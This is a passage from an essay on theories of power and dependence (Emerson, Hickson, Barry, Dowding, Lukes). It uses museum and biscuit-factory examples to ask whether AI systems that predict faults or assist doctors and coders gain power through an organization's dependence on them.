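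This doesn't require her to intend the outcome whenever she brings it about. However, people who can reliably bring about one outcome rather than another can usually do so because they can choose it. Lukes takes a similar idea from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who calls most human powers "two-way" because a person can decide not to use them. Some human powers are not two-way. For example, people who hear a sentence in their own language can't decide not to understand it. If such passive powers count, then not every power depends on choice, even if everyone who has passive powers is also able to choose.

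The calculation for the two water department employees shows what remains in dispute. It compared the chances of an outcome when someone tries to get it and when they do not, which makes no sense for something that cannot try. One can replace trying with behaviour:

P(O | it does X) − P(O | it does not do X)

This version requires no intentions and applies to anything that can behave in more than one way. But it measures only how much difference the behaviour makes, and that would count as influence in the MIT lecture notes. A short-sighted neighbour would score highly for sending B indoors. Anyone who rejects the agency claim therefore has to explain what makes such a difference power.

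Some later writers define power more broadly. The sociologist Tom Burns proposes a causal theory in which material forces, social structures and the influence of agents are all kinds of power, and power may or may not be intentional. By contrast, the political theorist Guido Parietti, quoted in Busch-Jensen (2026), uses power to refer to "the possibilities open before an actor". He suspects that theories without such an actor describe something other than power. He suspects the same of theories that define power by its purposes, so he appears to reject the premise about getting what one wants while keeping something close to the agency claim.

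A human case may test that claim better than the official or the hydrologist. The sole owner of a chemicals company falls into a coma. His managers would like to sell one of the plants but put it off because he always opposed the sale. As long as they expect him to recover, he seems to keep some power over them, since he could dismiss them when he wakes. Then the doctors tell them that he will never wake. The managers may still keep the plant, out of loyalty or because the paperwork is too difficult, but it would be strange to say that he still has power over them. He seems to have lost it because they no longer expect him to want anything or to act on it.

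This supports the agency claim but does not settle it, because the owner has also stopped doing anything for the company, whereas a department that could never want anything might still repair the machines every morning.

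## Whether power without intention is only dependence

Everybody in a building may depend on its boiler, but hardly anybody would say that the boiler has power over them. A department that repaired the machines every morning but could never want anything would be rather like that boiler. If the three customs clerks have power merely because other people need their work, it is hard to see what they have that a boiler lacks, and the reduction objection is that they have nothing more.

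### Emerson's equation

The best-known account of how power and dependence are related comes from Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*. He disliked the habit of calling people or groups powerful as though power were a trait like height. Someone may dominate one colleague and give way to another, so he thought it empty to say that a person has power without saying over whom. In his view power belongs to a relation between two actors, and A's power over B equals B's dependence on A:

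Pab = Dba

In Emerson's account, B's dependence on A rises with B's "motivational investment" in what A provides and falls with the availability of alternatives. The cost of those alternatives also matters, so a distant rival supplier may do little to reduce B's dependence. Emerson did not specify exactly how investment and availability combine, because he thought only research could settle that.

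As an illustration, dependence can be calculated as investment divided by availability. Suppose a museum lends paintings to exhibitions abroad, and very few firms can move them safely. The museum's investment in getting them moved is 8 and the availability of other carriers is 2, so its dependence on its usual firm is 4. The firm's investment in the museum's business is 6, but it has plenty of other customers, so availability is also 6 and its dependence on the museum is 1. The firm's power over the museum is therefore 4, and the museum's power over the firm is 1. Emerson calls the difference, here 3, a power advantage.

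He thought such an imbalance is unstable and that four kinds of change can reduce it. The weaker side can care less about what it gets from the stronger side, or find it elsewhere. The stronger side can come to care more about the relation, often because the weaker side gives it status, or lose its alternatives because weaker actors join forces.

| What changes | Museum's dependence | Firm's dependence | Firm's power advantage |
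|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 / 2 = 4 | 6 / 6 = 1 | 3 |
| The museum loses interest in foreign exhibitions | 4 / 2 = 2 | 6 / 6 = 1 | 1 |
| A second carrier opens nearby | 8 / 4 = 2 | 6 / 6 = 1 | 1 |
| The firm becomes proud of carrying this museum's paintings | 8 / 2 = 4 | 9 / 6 = 1.5 | 2.5 |
| The region's museums start hiring carriers jointly | 8 / 2 = 4 | 6 / 1.5 = 4 | 0 |

In the last row neither side has an advantage, but each still has a good deal of power over the other. Emerson insists that equal power does not cancel out.

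Emerson also defines power separately from dependence, as the amount of resistance by B that A could potentially overcome. The firm might get the museum to accept a higher price or a late collection, or even to let it use the great hall for its Christmas party, which the museum would normally refuse. For Emerson, power can extend beyond the matter in which one side needs the other. In his example, someone who depends on another person for love and respect lets that person draw them into crime. A may have such power without using it, but it becomes visible only when A makes a demand that B would rather refuse.

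### Whether the equation defines power or explains it

If Emerson's equation is a definition, power is dependence because he uses the word that way, and no finding about organizations could disprove it. If it is an explanation, power and dependence are different things, and one could exist without the other.

Scholars of world politics have similarly argued over whether a country's power comes from other countries' dependence on it. David Baldwin's *Interdependence and power* describes a decade of controversy in which some scholars found the concept of dependence helpful for explaining who has power and others called it "unhelpful" and "misleading". According to E-International Relations, Baldwin made the more specific complaint that deriving power from uneven interdependence is a tautology.

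Emerson's wording leaves open whether power and dependence are the same thing. He writes that A's power is "equal to, and based upon" B's dependence, but a thing is not usually based upon itself. He also defines the two separately, which makes it possible to test the equation. A researcher could count the carriers within reach, ask how much the museum cares about foreign exhibitions, and then see which demands it gives in to. The equation could fail if the museum's director were too proud to give in to anybody, or if the firm never learned how few rivals it has. Cook and Emerson ran roughly this kind of test in a laboratory, where they varied people's alternatives and observed who got more.

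The test becomes circular if the researcher measures the museum's investment by how much it gives up to keep the firm. Dependence and power are then the same number, so the test cannot show the equation to be false. Emerson did not rule out this measure, because he offered no general way of measuring dependence or power and thought no single way could be correct.

The equation is best read as an explanation, though a looser one than the equals sign suggests. Greater dependence tends to give the other side more power, provided the researcher measures dependence by something other than concessions. This is a reason to think that power and dependence are not simply the same thing. But it does not establish what else is needed for dependence to produce power, or whether it involves intention.

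### What Emerson requires of an actor

For Emerson, an actor is a person or a group. He deliberately says very little else about actors because he wants a theory about relations, not about the wealth or skill of the people in them.

In Emerson's account, actors can gain power without understanding their position. In his example, two children have only each other to play with until a third moves into the neighbourhood and befriends one of them. Emerson predicts that the child with two playmates will slowly come to dominate the child with one, even if none of the three understands what is happening. The child with one playmate more often has nobody to play with, so he agrees more often to whatever the other proposes. The child with two playmates becomes aware of his power later, as he notices how often he gets his way.

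But the dominant child does propose things. Emerson's actors have goals, make demands and can "grant or deny" what others want from them. Applying the equation to a boiler, which does none of this, gives an absurd result. Suppose the museum's investment in warm, dry storerooms is 9, and the availability of other heating is 1. The museum's dependence on the boiler is then 9, and since the boiler has no goals, its dependence on the museum is 0. The boiler would have three times the power advantage of the transport firm. The museum could reduce that advantage by caring less about its paintings or by buying a second boiler, but it could not make the boiler more dependent on it by giving the boiler status or by forming an alliance with other museums.

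So Emerson's theory does not apply to boilers. But it excludes them by starting from actors, much as Hickson's starts from social units, and neither starting point explains why a boiler could not have power.

### The reduction objection

A critic of the structural reading can use that gap against it:

1. If a position in the flow of work is enough for power, then anything that people depend on in the same way has power.
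2. People depend in that way on boilers, rivers and payroll programs.
3. Boilers, rivers and payroll programs have no power over anybody.
4. So either position is not enough for power, or "power" here means only dependence.

The first premise looks unfair to Hickson and colleagues, who were writing about departments. But if departments have power because they can do something that boilers cannot, then position alone is not enough to give power.

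The second premise holds better for some of the examples than for others. A river that cools a brewery's machinery provides something the brewery needs but copes with no uncertainty, so it would fail the first condition in Hickson's theory. A boiler with a thermostat copes with the weather and can be hard to replace in the middle of January. A payroll program copes with late changes to people's hours and can be hard to replace on the day before payday.

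As for the third premise, people talk about the power of a river, but they usually mean its power to turn a wheel or flood a street. Few would say that it has power over the mayor. This is some evidence about how people use the word, but a good theory could justify using it differently.

The conclusion also leaves open the possibility that power is dependence plus something else, which the critic has to reject to reach the reduction objection.

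### From the weather to a department with discretion

One way to look for what power requires beyond dependence is to start with something that plainly has no power and add abilities until it does. The museum depends on all of the following.

A museum's café manager plans her orders around the weather because wet Saturdays bring twice as many visitors as dry ones. A boiler keeps the storerooms at a steady temperature. A payroll program pays only the staff whose timesheets have arrived by noon on Thursday. A clerk follows a manual to issue storeroom passes and does not know how many curators are waiting for them. A facilities department repairs lights, locks and display cases in whatever order its head thinks best, and he knows who is waiting.

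| | Varies what it does | Responds to what people do | Can withhold | Has interests that its position can serve | Knows that others depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Boiler | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Payroll program | Yes | Yes | Only as somebody has instructed | No | No |
| Rule-following clerk | Yes | Yes | Yes, by breaking the rules | Yes | No |
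| Department with discretion | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the rules | Yes | Yes |

Varying what one does cannot be enough for power, since the weather varies constantly without having any. Responding to people is not enough either. A boiler burns more fuel when somebody opens a window, but this gives people some control over the boiler without giving it any over them.

The payroll program is a harder case because it affects behaviour. Staff fill in their timesheets on Thursday mornings to meet the deadline, and one could say that the program withholds pay from those who miss it. A boiler that shuts down when the pressure gets too high does something similar, so the program is not sharply different from a boiler. But somebody in finance chose the deadline and the penalty, and the program only applies them. Curators could not change when they are paid by being polite or rude to it.

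Lukes and Haglund would count inaction as a use of power, rather than merely not doing something, only if the actor could feasibly have acted and others could hold it responsible for not acting. The program fails the second condition. Anything else that nobody can hold responsible would also fail it, however freely it varied what it did, so someone who agrees with Morriss that power does not imply responsibility will want a different test.

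The clerk can withhold a pass in a fuller sense. The manual tells him to take applications in order, but he could still put one at the bottom of the pile or lose it, so a sensible curator would avoid being rude to him. He has a little power, even if he has never thought of using it. If a supervisor checked the pile every hour and corrected anything out of order, he would have almost no power, though the curators would need their passes just as much.

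The clerk is also the first in the series to have interests, such as a quiet afternoon or a secure job. He gains two abilities at once in the table, so it is unclear which gives him power. The museum's textile curator helps to separate them. Her office is always pleasantly warm because it shares its heating with the textile store. Her position serves her interests very well, but she can't offer or withhold the heat, and it gives her no power over anybody.

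The case of a judge is nearly the reverse. Lukes and Haglund point out that when a judge sentences a defendant or declares a company bankrupt, her own wants and interests are supposed to be irrelevant. She may gain nothing from the decision and still have a great deal of power over the people it affects, so power does not have to serve the interests of whoever has it. But a judge could still care about the result, and her case therefore does not show that something that cannot have interests could have power.

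The head of facilities knows that others depend on him. This knowledge makes his power easier to use, but the hydrologist in the city water department had power without it.

The ability to give or withhold is therefore the most promising ingredient, if it has two further features. First, people must be able to affect what they get by how they act towards the provider. Second, nobody else can have already settled what they will get. A machine that drew lots to decide which display case came first would have only the second feature. Its choices would be unpredictable, but nobody would have a reason to please it. The payroll program has only the first feature. "Discretion" is a reasonable name for the combination, provided it includes what people can get away with as well as what the rules allow.

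Discretion comes in degrees, and a person can have it without planning to gain from it. A head of facilities who had never thought about his own advantage, and who chose jobs by walking around and seeing what looked broken, would still have discretion. This account also fits Crozier's observation that people bargain over what the rules leave open, but it does not require them to bargain.

### Benefiting from a position and being able to change things

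The warm textile curator has what some political theorists call luck. Brian Barry, as Lukes and Haglund quote him, defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying. Decisiveness is how much trying raises that probability, which is the difference calculated earlier for the two water department employees. For Barry, power depends on more than decisiveness in the actual situation. It grows with the range of other people's unfavourable preferences that someone could overcome. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica, but that does not make it more powerful.

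Suppose the textile curator and the museum's heating engineer both want the heating left on at weekends. The invented figures below give the chance that it stays on, depending on what the managers think.

| The managers are | Curator says nothing | Curator asks | Engineer says nothing | Engineer asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | 95% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Undecided | 50% | 52% | 50% | 90% |
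| Opposed | 5% | 6% | 5% | 55% |

When the managers are in favour, the curator and the engineer look almost equally successful, and asking makes hardly any difference for either. Averaged over all three situations, asking raises the curator's chance by 1 percentage point and the engineer's by 31. The engineer can explain what frozen pipes would do to the paintings, and the managers know that he will decide how quickly to come out on a Sunday night. A researcher who recorded only who got what they wanted in a good year would miss this difference in how much asking helps.

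Keith Dowding builds on Barry's distinction. He defines an actor's power by how likely it is to get what it wants by acting, across situations that differ only in what everybody else prefers. A change in other people's preferences therefore changes an actor's luck but not its power. Some groups, he argues, are systematically lucky, because the way a society is organized regularly gives them what they want without their having to act. He warns against a "blame fallacy", the assumption that wherever some people are powerless, powerful people must be stopping them.

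That warning matters for the reduction objection. If the museum's boiler fails and the staff are powerless to get warm for a week, it does not follow that anyone has power over them. They may have failed to replace the boiler because each department hoped another would pay for it. In *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, a later reply to commentators, Dowding again discusses how powerlessness depends on collective action problems like this one.

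Barry's distinction has a weakness, though. The managers might leave the heating on because they are nervous of annoying the engineer, even though he has never mentioned it. He gets what he wants without trying, so by Barry's definition he is lucky, like the curator. But the curator is warm because textiles need heat, whereas the engineer gets his way because of what he could do.

Lukes and Haglund make a similar objection to Dowding's claim that capitalists are systematically lucky. Politicians depend on how business behaves for re-election, so capitalists constrain them through ordinary decisions about whether to invest, without having to try. Lukes and Haglund argue that calling this luck avoids explaining it. They also accuse Dowding of ignoring history, because an advantage that looks like luck today may result from earlier political decisions.

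Dowding's partial answer is that a powerful group can respond when somebody challenges its interests, while a group that is only lucky cannot. In *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck* (2003), he defends his definitions against Barry's criticisms, arguing that they produce fewer anomalies and give empirical research a better foundation. Asking what would happen under a challenge does separate the engineer from the curator, even if neither ever says a word. Lukes and Haglund are right that one also has to ask *why* someone gets what they want without trying, which "luck" does not explain.

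Barry's measure compares trying with not trying and getting what one wants with not getting it. A boiler can neither try nor want anything, so it has no score on this measure, not even zero. Dowding also defines "social power" as the ability *deliberately* to change other people's incentives. Something must therefore be able to act deliberately to have social power, but it need not ever have done so. The customs clerks have that ability, although they have never used it.

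### Replies to the objection

The most direct reply is to deny the third premise and accept that things have power. Some sociologists of science and technology argue that machines and documents act, as people do, and that an organization consists of both people and things. The reply has some appeal for anyone who wants to know what could disrupt their work, because a boiler failure and a strike can do equal damage. But it makes power so common that we would need another word for what the head of facilities has and the boiler does not. The curators can ask him to reconsider, offer him something or complain to his superiors, but they can do none of this with the boiler.

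A second reply is that only something with discretion can have power. On this view, coping, being hard to replace and being central are no longer enough for power, but strategic intent is still unnecessary. This is a modest change to the structural reading, which now takes "control" in the stronger sense that Hickson's paper left unclear. Saunders's partly successful attempt to add control of contingencies to the theory suggests that the change may also improve its predictions.

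One could object that appealing to discretion reintroduces intention, because only something with aims can choose. In the museum, everyone who can favour one person over another does have aims. But the reply depends on what someone can do, not on what they want, and something might respond flexibly to how people treat it without wanting anything.

A third reply is that the power belongs to whoever controls the thing people depend on. If people hand in timesheets on Thursday because of the payroll program, the power belongs to the finance department, which set the deadline and could move it. This explains why staff who want a later deadline write to finance. On this view, dependence on a thing can also give power to a person, as when a landlord has power over tenants because only he may repair their boiler.

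The reply works less well when control is divided or absent. Nobody controls the weather, for example, and the person who wrote an old payroll program may have retired, leaving a deadline that nobody in finance knows how to change. The director has power over whether the museum keeps the program, since she could buy a new one, but that would take longer and cost more than moving a deadline. Insisting that somebody must have the rest of the power would repeat the blame fallacy.

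Where neither discretion nor a controller can be found, dependence need not be called power, but it can still matter a great deal for other reasons. This concedes to the critic only that some alleged cases of power are just dependence. Gulati and Sytch (2007) studied how two large American car makers dealt with their suppliers. They distinguished the difference between the two sides' dependence, which gives one side an advantage, from the sum. They found that a high sum improved the relationship's performance for the manufacturer, and they explain this by the closer ties that come with it, such as trust, joint work and better exchange of information. A study that treated every dependence as somebody's power would have missed this effect.

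The last three replies can all be right, because they are about different cases. The facilities department has power of its own, the payroll program gives power to the people who can change it, and the museum merely depends on the weather. The reduction objection succeeds against a version of the structural reading in which position alone gives power, but not against one that also requires discretion.

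### What "power" explains

A critic might still say that discretion is only one more fact about the relation, and that dependence and discretion together explain everything without the word "power". The word is dispensable if one always mentions both, but one cannot drop discretion and keep only dependence.

Two museums could have equally old buildings, equally fragile display cases and no outside firm willing to do repairs. In one, the director's office makes the facilities department take jobs in the order they arrive. In the other, the head of facilities chooses which jobs to do first. The curators depend on repairs equally in both museums, but in the second they have a reason to support him when he wants longer closing hours or a larger workshop, neither of which has anything to do with their display cases.

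Dependence explains why the curators wait, but not why they would give way on other matters, which Emerson emphasized when he refused to limit power to one domain. Dependence also suggests the wrong remedy. A museum would have to buy sturdier cases or find another repair firm to depend less on repairs, but it could reduce the power of its head of facilities just by making him follow a list, even though the cases would break as often as before.

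A researcher could check this by comparing how often curators in such museums gave way on matters unrelated to repairs. The researcher would also need to ask what the curators believed, since those who wrongly thought the rule-bound department could do them favours might give way just as often. If the curators in the second museum knew that its head of facilities could favour them and still gave way no more often than the others, there would be little reason to say that he had anything more than their dependence on him.

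## How far AI systems meet Hickson's conditions for power

A biscuit factory has forty machines, and for years six fitters kept them running. The two oldest could tell from the sound of a mixer that one of its bearings would fail within a month. Then the factory bought an AI system that reads sensors for vibration, heat and electric current, predicts which machine will fail, and suggests a cause when one stops. The fitters still make the repairs, but nobody predicts failures by listening to the mixers any more.

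Crozier's maintenance workers got much of their power from being the only people who could deal with breakdowns. In this invented factory, software now does some of that work. On the structural reading, its power ranking depends on how well it copes with uncertainty, how hard it is to replace and how central its work is, regardless of intent. Hickson's team wrote about departments, so scoring software takes their theory beyond its original scope. The scores also ignore discretion, so a critic could say that a high score shows only that the factory depends on the software. Still, the conditions are specific enough to compare with what AI systems did in 2025 and 2026.

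### Forecasts, prevention and exceptions

Suppose the machines develop 20 faults a month, and each unpredicted fault stops a machine for six hours. Without prediction, the factory would lose 120 hours of machine time a month. The fitters used to catch 8 of the faults early and repair each in a planned one-hour stop, which reduced the loss to 80 hours.

The system catches 14. Its diagnoses also shorten the other six stops to four hours each, because the fitters spend less time looking for the cause. But it raises 10 false alarms a month, and each costs an hour. The factory now loses 72 hours fewer than it would with no prediction:

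14 × 1 + 6 × 4 + 10 × 1 = 48 hours

The system copes mostly by supplying information, not by preventing trouble or absorbing its effects. A warning prevents a stoppage only if a fitter then changes the bearing. If the fitters were too busy to act on any warnings, each of the 20 faults would stop a machine for four hours, and the factory would lose 80 hours even though the forecasts were just as accurate. The fitters therefore deserve some of the credit for coping.

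AI tools for colonoscopy work in a similar way. As a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, the software marks possible growths on the screen. The doctor decides whether to remove them to help prevent cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomized trials with more than 36,000 patients. In those trials, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it.

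But the benefit depends on who uses the tool. At Zhou's own hospital, a three-month trial found no significant difference, and the unit stopped using the tool. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested the same tool at three Norwegian clinics. Inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 39.5% of examinations with it, up from 31.9% before. Experienced doctors did no better with it. Similarly, a system that catches 14 faults adds much more in a factory whose fitters catch 8 than in one whose fitters catch 13.

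There is less evidence that AI systems cope with exceptions as they occur. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) describes systems that could decide routine applications and pass ambiguous ones to officials. Officials would still handle most of the uncertainty, even if the system decided most of the cases. The biscuit factory's system similarly recognizes faults that resemble earlier ones, and the fitters have to work out the rest.

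AI agents that write code do more of the work themselves, but people seem to keep much of the uncertain part. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at the AI company Anthropic, which the company published in December 2025. More than half said they could fully hand off only 0 to 20% of their work to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They mostly gave it tasks that were easy to check and where mistakes would do little harm. These figures are self-reported by employees of the company that sells Claude, and they may already be out of date. If they are roughly right, an AI model can do a lot of an organization's work without coping with much of its uncertainty, like the accountants in the brewery.

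AI systems also introduce some uncertainty. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports that the number of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services rose nearly tenfold after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Most had a fairly low impact, and many more people were using the services by then, so the increase does not show that the services became less reliable. But a planner who relies on an AI system for a forecast now also has to consider that the system may fail to produce it.

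### Switching to another system

In June 2026, an unusual interruption showed how easily people could replace one AI model with another. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small number of organizations that defend computer systems. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. The order left Anthropic little choice but to suspend both models for everybody because, as *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, the company could not check users' nationality in real time. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after 19 days.

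Hua used the suspension as a natural experiment, comparing 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days with 8,908 who used an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, and never used Fable 5. Pull requests are proposed changes to a program that somebody has to merge into it, and Hua measured success by the share merged within a week. Comparing how this share changed in the two groups over the same days controls for anything that affected everybody, such as a holiday.

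While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of the first group's pull requests named it. During the suspension, 0.9% did, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 percentage points lower on a standard coding test. Yet developers' merge rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). They opened about five pull requests a day before, during and after the suspension. When they could use Fable 5 again, only 26.9% of their pull requests named it.

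Merging is a rather weak measure of useful work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. Developers were already getting more than 90% of their pull requests merged, so a better model could not raise the rate much. It might also have saved them effort that the study did not record. In one of Hua's alternative calculations, which included all pull requests and weighted every developer equally, Fable 5 raised the merge rate by a statistically significant 3.6 points. But five ordinary upgrades to newer models did not raise the rate, which makes it more plausible that neighbouring models can replace each other in everyday coding.

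The suspension was a weak test of dependence for two other reasons. Developers had used Fable 5 for only three days, too short a time to forget how they had worked without it. They could also switch to another model from the same company, since Anthropic told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that all its other models would remain available. The ease of the switch therefore shows that developers could replace one model, but not that they could have replaced Anthropic, let alone worked without AI.

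Mythos 5 may have been harder to replace. Anthropic claims that it can find and exploit weaknesses in software more effectively than any other model. If so, the organizations that used it for defence had no equal alternative until they regained access, which some did after the US government gave its approval on 26 June. Anthropic's account of the interruption gives no figure for their losses. The law firm Steptoe advised readers in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* not to let anything critical depend on a single tool or model, but this warning about what could happen is not evidence that the interruption caused harm.

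Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 had a similar result. *Beyond Code* (2025) found that Italian developers' output did not change significantly overall, although they resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced developers produced more and better work during the ban, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also reports. The models of 2023 could do much less than those of 2026, so we can infer little from these results about how much a ban would disrupt work now.

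Suppose a second supplier's system would catch 13 faults in the biscuit factory, with the same number of false alarms and equally good diagnoses. The factory would then lose 51 hours a month instead of 48. But the second system is a substitute only if the factory can switch to it quickly. If fitting new sensors takes three months, it is no substitute during that time.

The new system might also lack the records of earlier breakdowns. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that when only one side keeps a full record of a relationship, it has an advantage whether or not it exploits the record. They write about consumers and offer a theory rather than evidence, but their argument applies to suppliers too. If only the first supplier holds three years of sensor readings, the second supplier's system might catch just 9 faults at first, and the factory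 would lose 63 hours a month. A contract that gave the factory its own copy of the readings would remove most of that disadvantage.

Equally accurate systems can also give different advice. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that an organization can change its instructions to a commercial AI model but not the training the vendor used to shape the model's recommendations. Park gave 20 decisions, each with two options, to commercial models and to an open model before and after such training. The training made the open model much less likely to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave a good reason to, and the commercial models were about as rigid or more so.

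Park also calculates how far a model's behaviour has to move before it recommends the other option as often as not. If the model normally recommends an option with probability *p*, the distance is

½ × ln[1 / (4p(1 − p))]

This distance is 0.51 when *p* is 0.90 and 1.61 when it is 0.99. Suppose one supplier's system advises stopping a doubtful oven 90 times out of 100, and another's does so 99 times. Before Christmas, the planners might accept more risk to keep the ovens running. They would have to move the second system about three times as far as the first, and its vendor may not allow that much adjustment. Park tested invented business decisions, not factory systems, but the results give some reason not to assume that a second supplier's system will do the same job.

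### Falling back on people

If the factory has no second supplier, it has to go back to its fitters, which works only if they can still do what they used to do.

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou summarizes. The centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but the share of unassisted examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

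A fall of about a fifth in three months is striking for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience, but the comparison was not randomized and the patients differed somewhat between the periods. Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggests that workload could explain the result, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the tool arrived. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill.

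The Norwegian trial found no such loss. Its 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Between the first phase and the last, the share of examinations in which experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres fell from 28.3% to 27.2%. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was significant once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. Six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

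Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a loss of skill might fade once people have to work without it. That would be reassuring for the biscuit factory, where the fitters must perform well after the system has gone. However, three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. They had also gained a year or more of experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

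Both studies followed doctors who could already do the work without AI. The factory faces a different problem when its two oldest fitters retire, because their successors have never had to recognize a failing bearing by its sound. If the system stopped, these successors might catch 2 faults a month and need seven hours to find and repair each of the others. The factory would then lose 128 hours a month, more than if skilled fitters repaired every fault without predicting any.

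Wuttke and colleagues expect something similar in government. As an administration replaces experienced staff with AI, the decision becomes harder to reverse, even if the system performs badly. In their survey experiment in the United Kingdom, people read short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services, some run by officials and some using AI. Descriptions of efficient AI services raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when a description stressed a problem such as irreversible dependence. The experiment shows that people dislike this kind of dependence when it is pointed out, but not how dependent any government has become. A government that looks only at efficiency may not discover its dependence until it tries to stop using AI.

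### What stops when the system stops

The biscuit factory's system has high pervasiveness because it is connected to many people's work. The fitters follow its warnings, the storekeeper orders parts because of them, planners schedule the ovens around planned repairs, and salespeople promise delivery dates based on the schedule. Its immediacy is fairly low. If it fails on a Monday, the fitters lose its diagnoses at once, but the factory keeps making biscuits. Its warnings usually come about ten days ahead, so the fitters still have a list to work through, and the first faults it would have caught come later.

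Outages of real AI services show a similar difference between running something and developing it. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of such outages, includes a study of 8,997 blockchain addresses belonging to people who run automated trading programs. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of addresses releasing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was 82% the next day and 66% the day after, then rose to 123% on the third day after the outage. The outage delayed new programs for days, while existing programs kept trading throughout.

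In coding, a model can be used in most of someone's work without being important to it. In Hua's study, Fable 5's share of its users' pull requests fell from more than four-fifths to almost none within a day of the order, but the users' work continued. Counting the tasks that pass through an AI system can therefore exaggerate how central it is. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers who went four days without such tools, argues that most research may instead miss how deeply people have built AI into their work, because it studies AI while it is available.

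A small change in procedure can make a system much more central. Suppose the factory's insurer required that no machine start in the morning until the system had cleared it. Its forecasts would be no better, but if the system failed at six o'clock, forty machines would be idle by seven.

### Where the system ranks

The product rule used earlier for the brewery can combine these conditions. The system saves 72 hours a month compared with no prediction, so its coping score can be 7.2, the hours divided by ten. Its score for difficulty of replacement can be the extra hours the factory would lose each month without it, also divided by ten. Pervasiveness of 8 and immediacy of 4 average to a centrality of 6.

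Among the factory's other departments, production gets 6 for coping, 7 for difficulty of replacement and 7 for centrality, which multiply to 294. Sales gets 150 (6 × 5 × 5) and maintenance 120 (4 × 6 × 5). In the table, only the factory's alternative to the system changes.

| What the factory can fall back on | Hours lost per month | Extra hours | Hard to replace | System's product | System's rank |
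|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitters who never learned to predict faults | 128 | 80 | 8.0 | 346 | First |
| Fitters who catch 6 faults early | 90 | 42 | 4.2 | 181 | Second |
| Fitters who still catch 8 | 80 | 32 | 3.2 | 138 | Third |
| A second supplier without the old records | 63 | 15 | 1.5 | 65 | Fourth |
| A second supplier with the old records | 51 | 3 | 0.3 | 13 | Fourth |

The system copes equally well in every row. It ranks above production only when the fitters have lost almost all their ability to predict faults, or never had it. A fall from 8 early catches to 6, which is a little larger than the fall in the Polish study, is not enough to put the system above production. If a department's power instead equals its lowest score, the system ties with production for first place in the top row, and comes last if the fitters still catch 8 faults or a second supplier is ready.

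The insurer's rule would raise immediacy to 10 and centrality to 9. The system would then score 518 with unskilled fitters and 207 with skilled ones, so it would no longer rank below sales even with skilled fitters. It would still rank last if a second supplier's system could clear the machines the same morning.

The factory could keep its fitters in practice by having them look after ten of the forty machines without the system. If those machines had a quarter of the faults, this would take 8 extra hours a month. In a month without the system, the practice would save 48 hours, the difference between 128 and 80. It would save time overall only if the factory expected to be without the system for more than about one month in seven, or 52 days a year. An interruption as long as the suspension of Fable 5 would be far too short. This is also a favorable estimate of the benefit of practice, because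 the Polish doctors performed some examinations without AI and still seemed to get worse at them.

A manager who counted only lost hours would therefore let the skill lapse, and the system would move from third place to first though nobody had tried to make it indispensable. A second supplier would make practising the skill seem even less worthwhile. After a few years, the factory could replace either system with the other but could no longer manage without at least one of them.

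## Who holds the power when an AI system copes with the uncertainty

A biscuit factory whose fitters can no longer predict breakdowns depends on the AI system that now predicts them. Planners arrange their week around the system's warnings, but it is less clear who, if anyone, gains power over the planners as a result. It might be the maintenance manager who acts on the warnings, the people who configured the system, or the system itself.

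Most writers who discuss these answers have governments, online platforms or whole societies in mind, so their arguments need some adjustment to fit a factory.

### The people who use the system

A maintenance manager who uses software to decide which machine her fitters should repair first seems to have the same power as she would if she used a pencil and a list. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) largely takes this view in *Automatic Authorities*. He holds that one person has power over another if they can make the other's life go better or worse, change the other's options, or influence what the other believes and wants. A lender that uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan has this power over the applicants.

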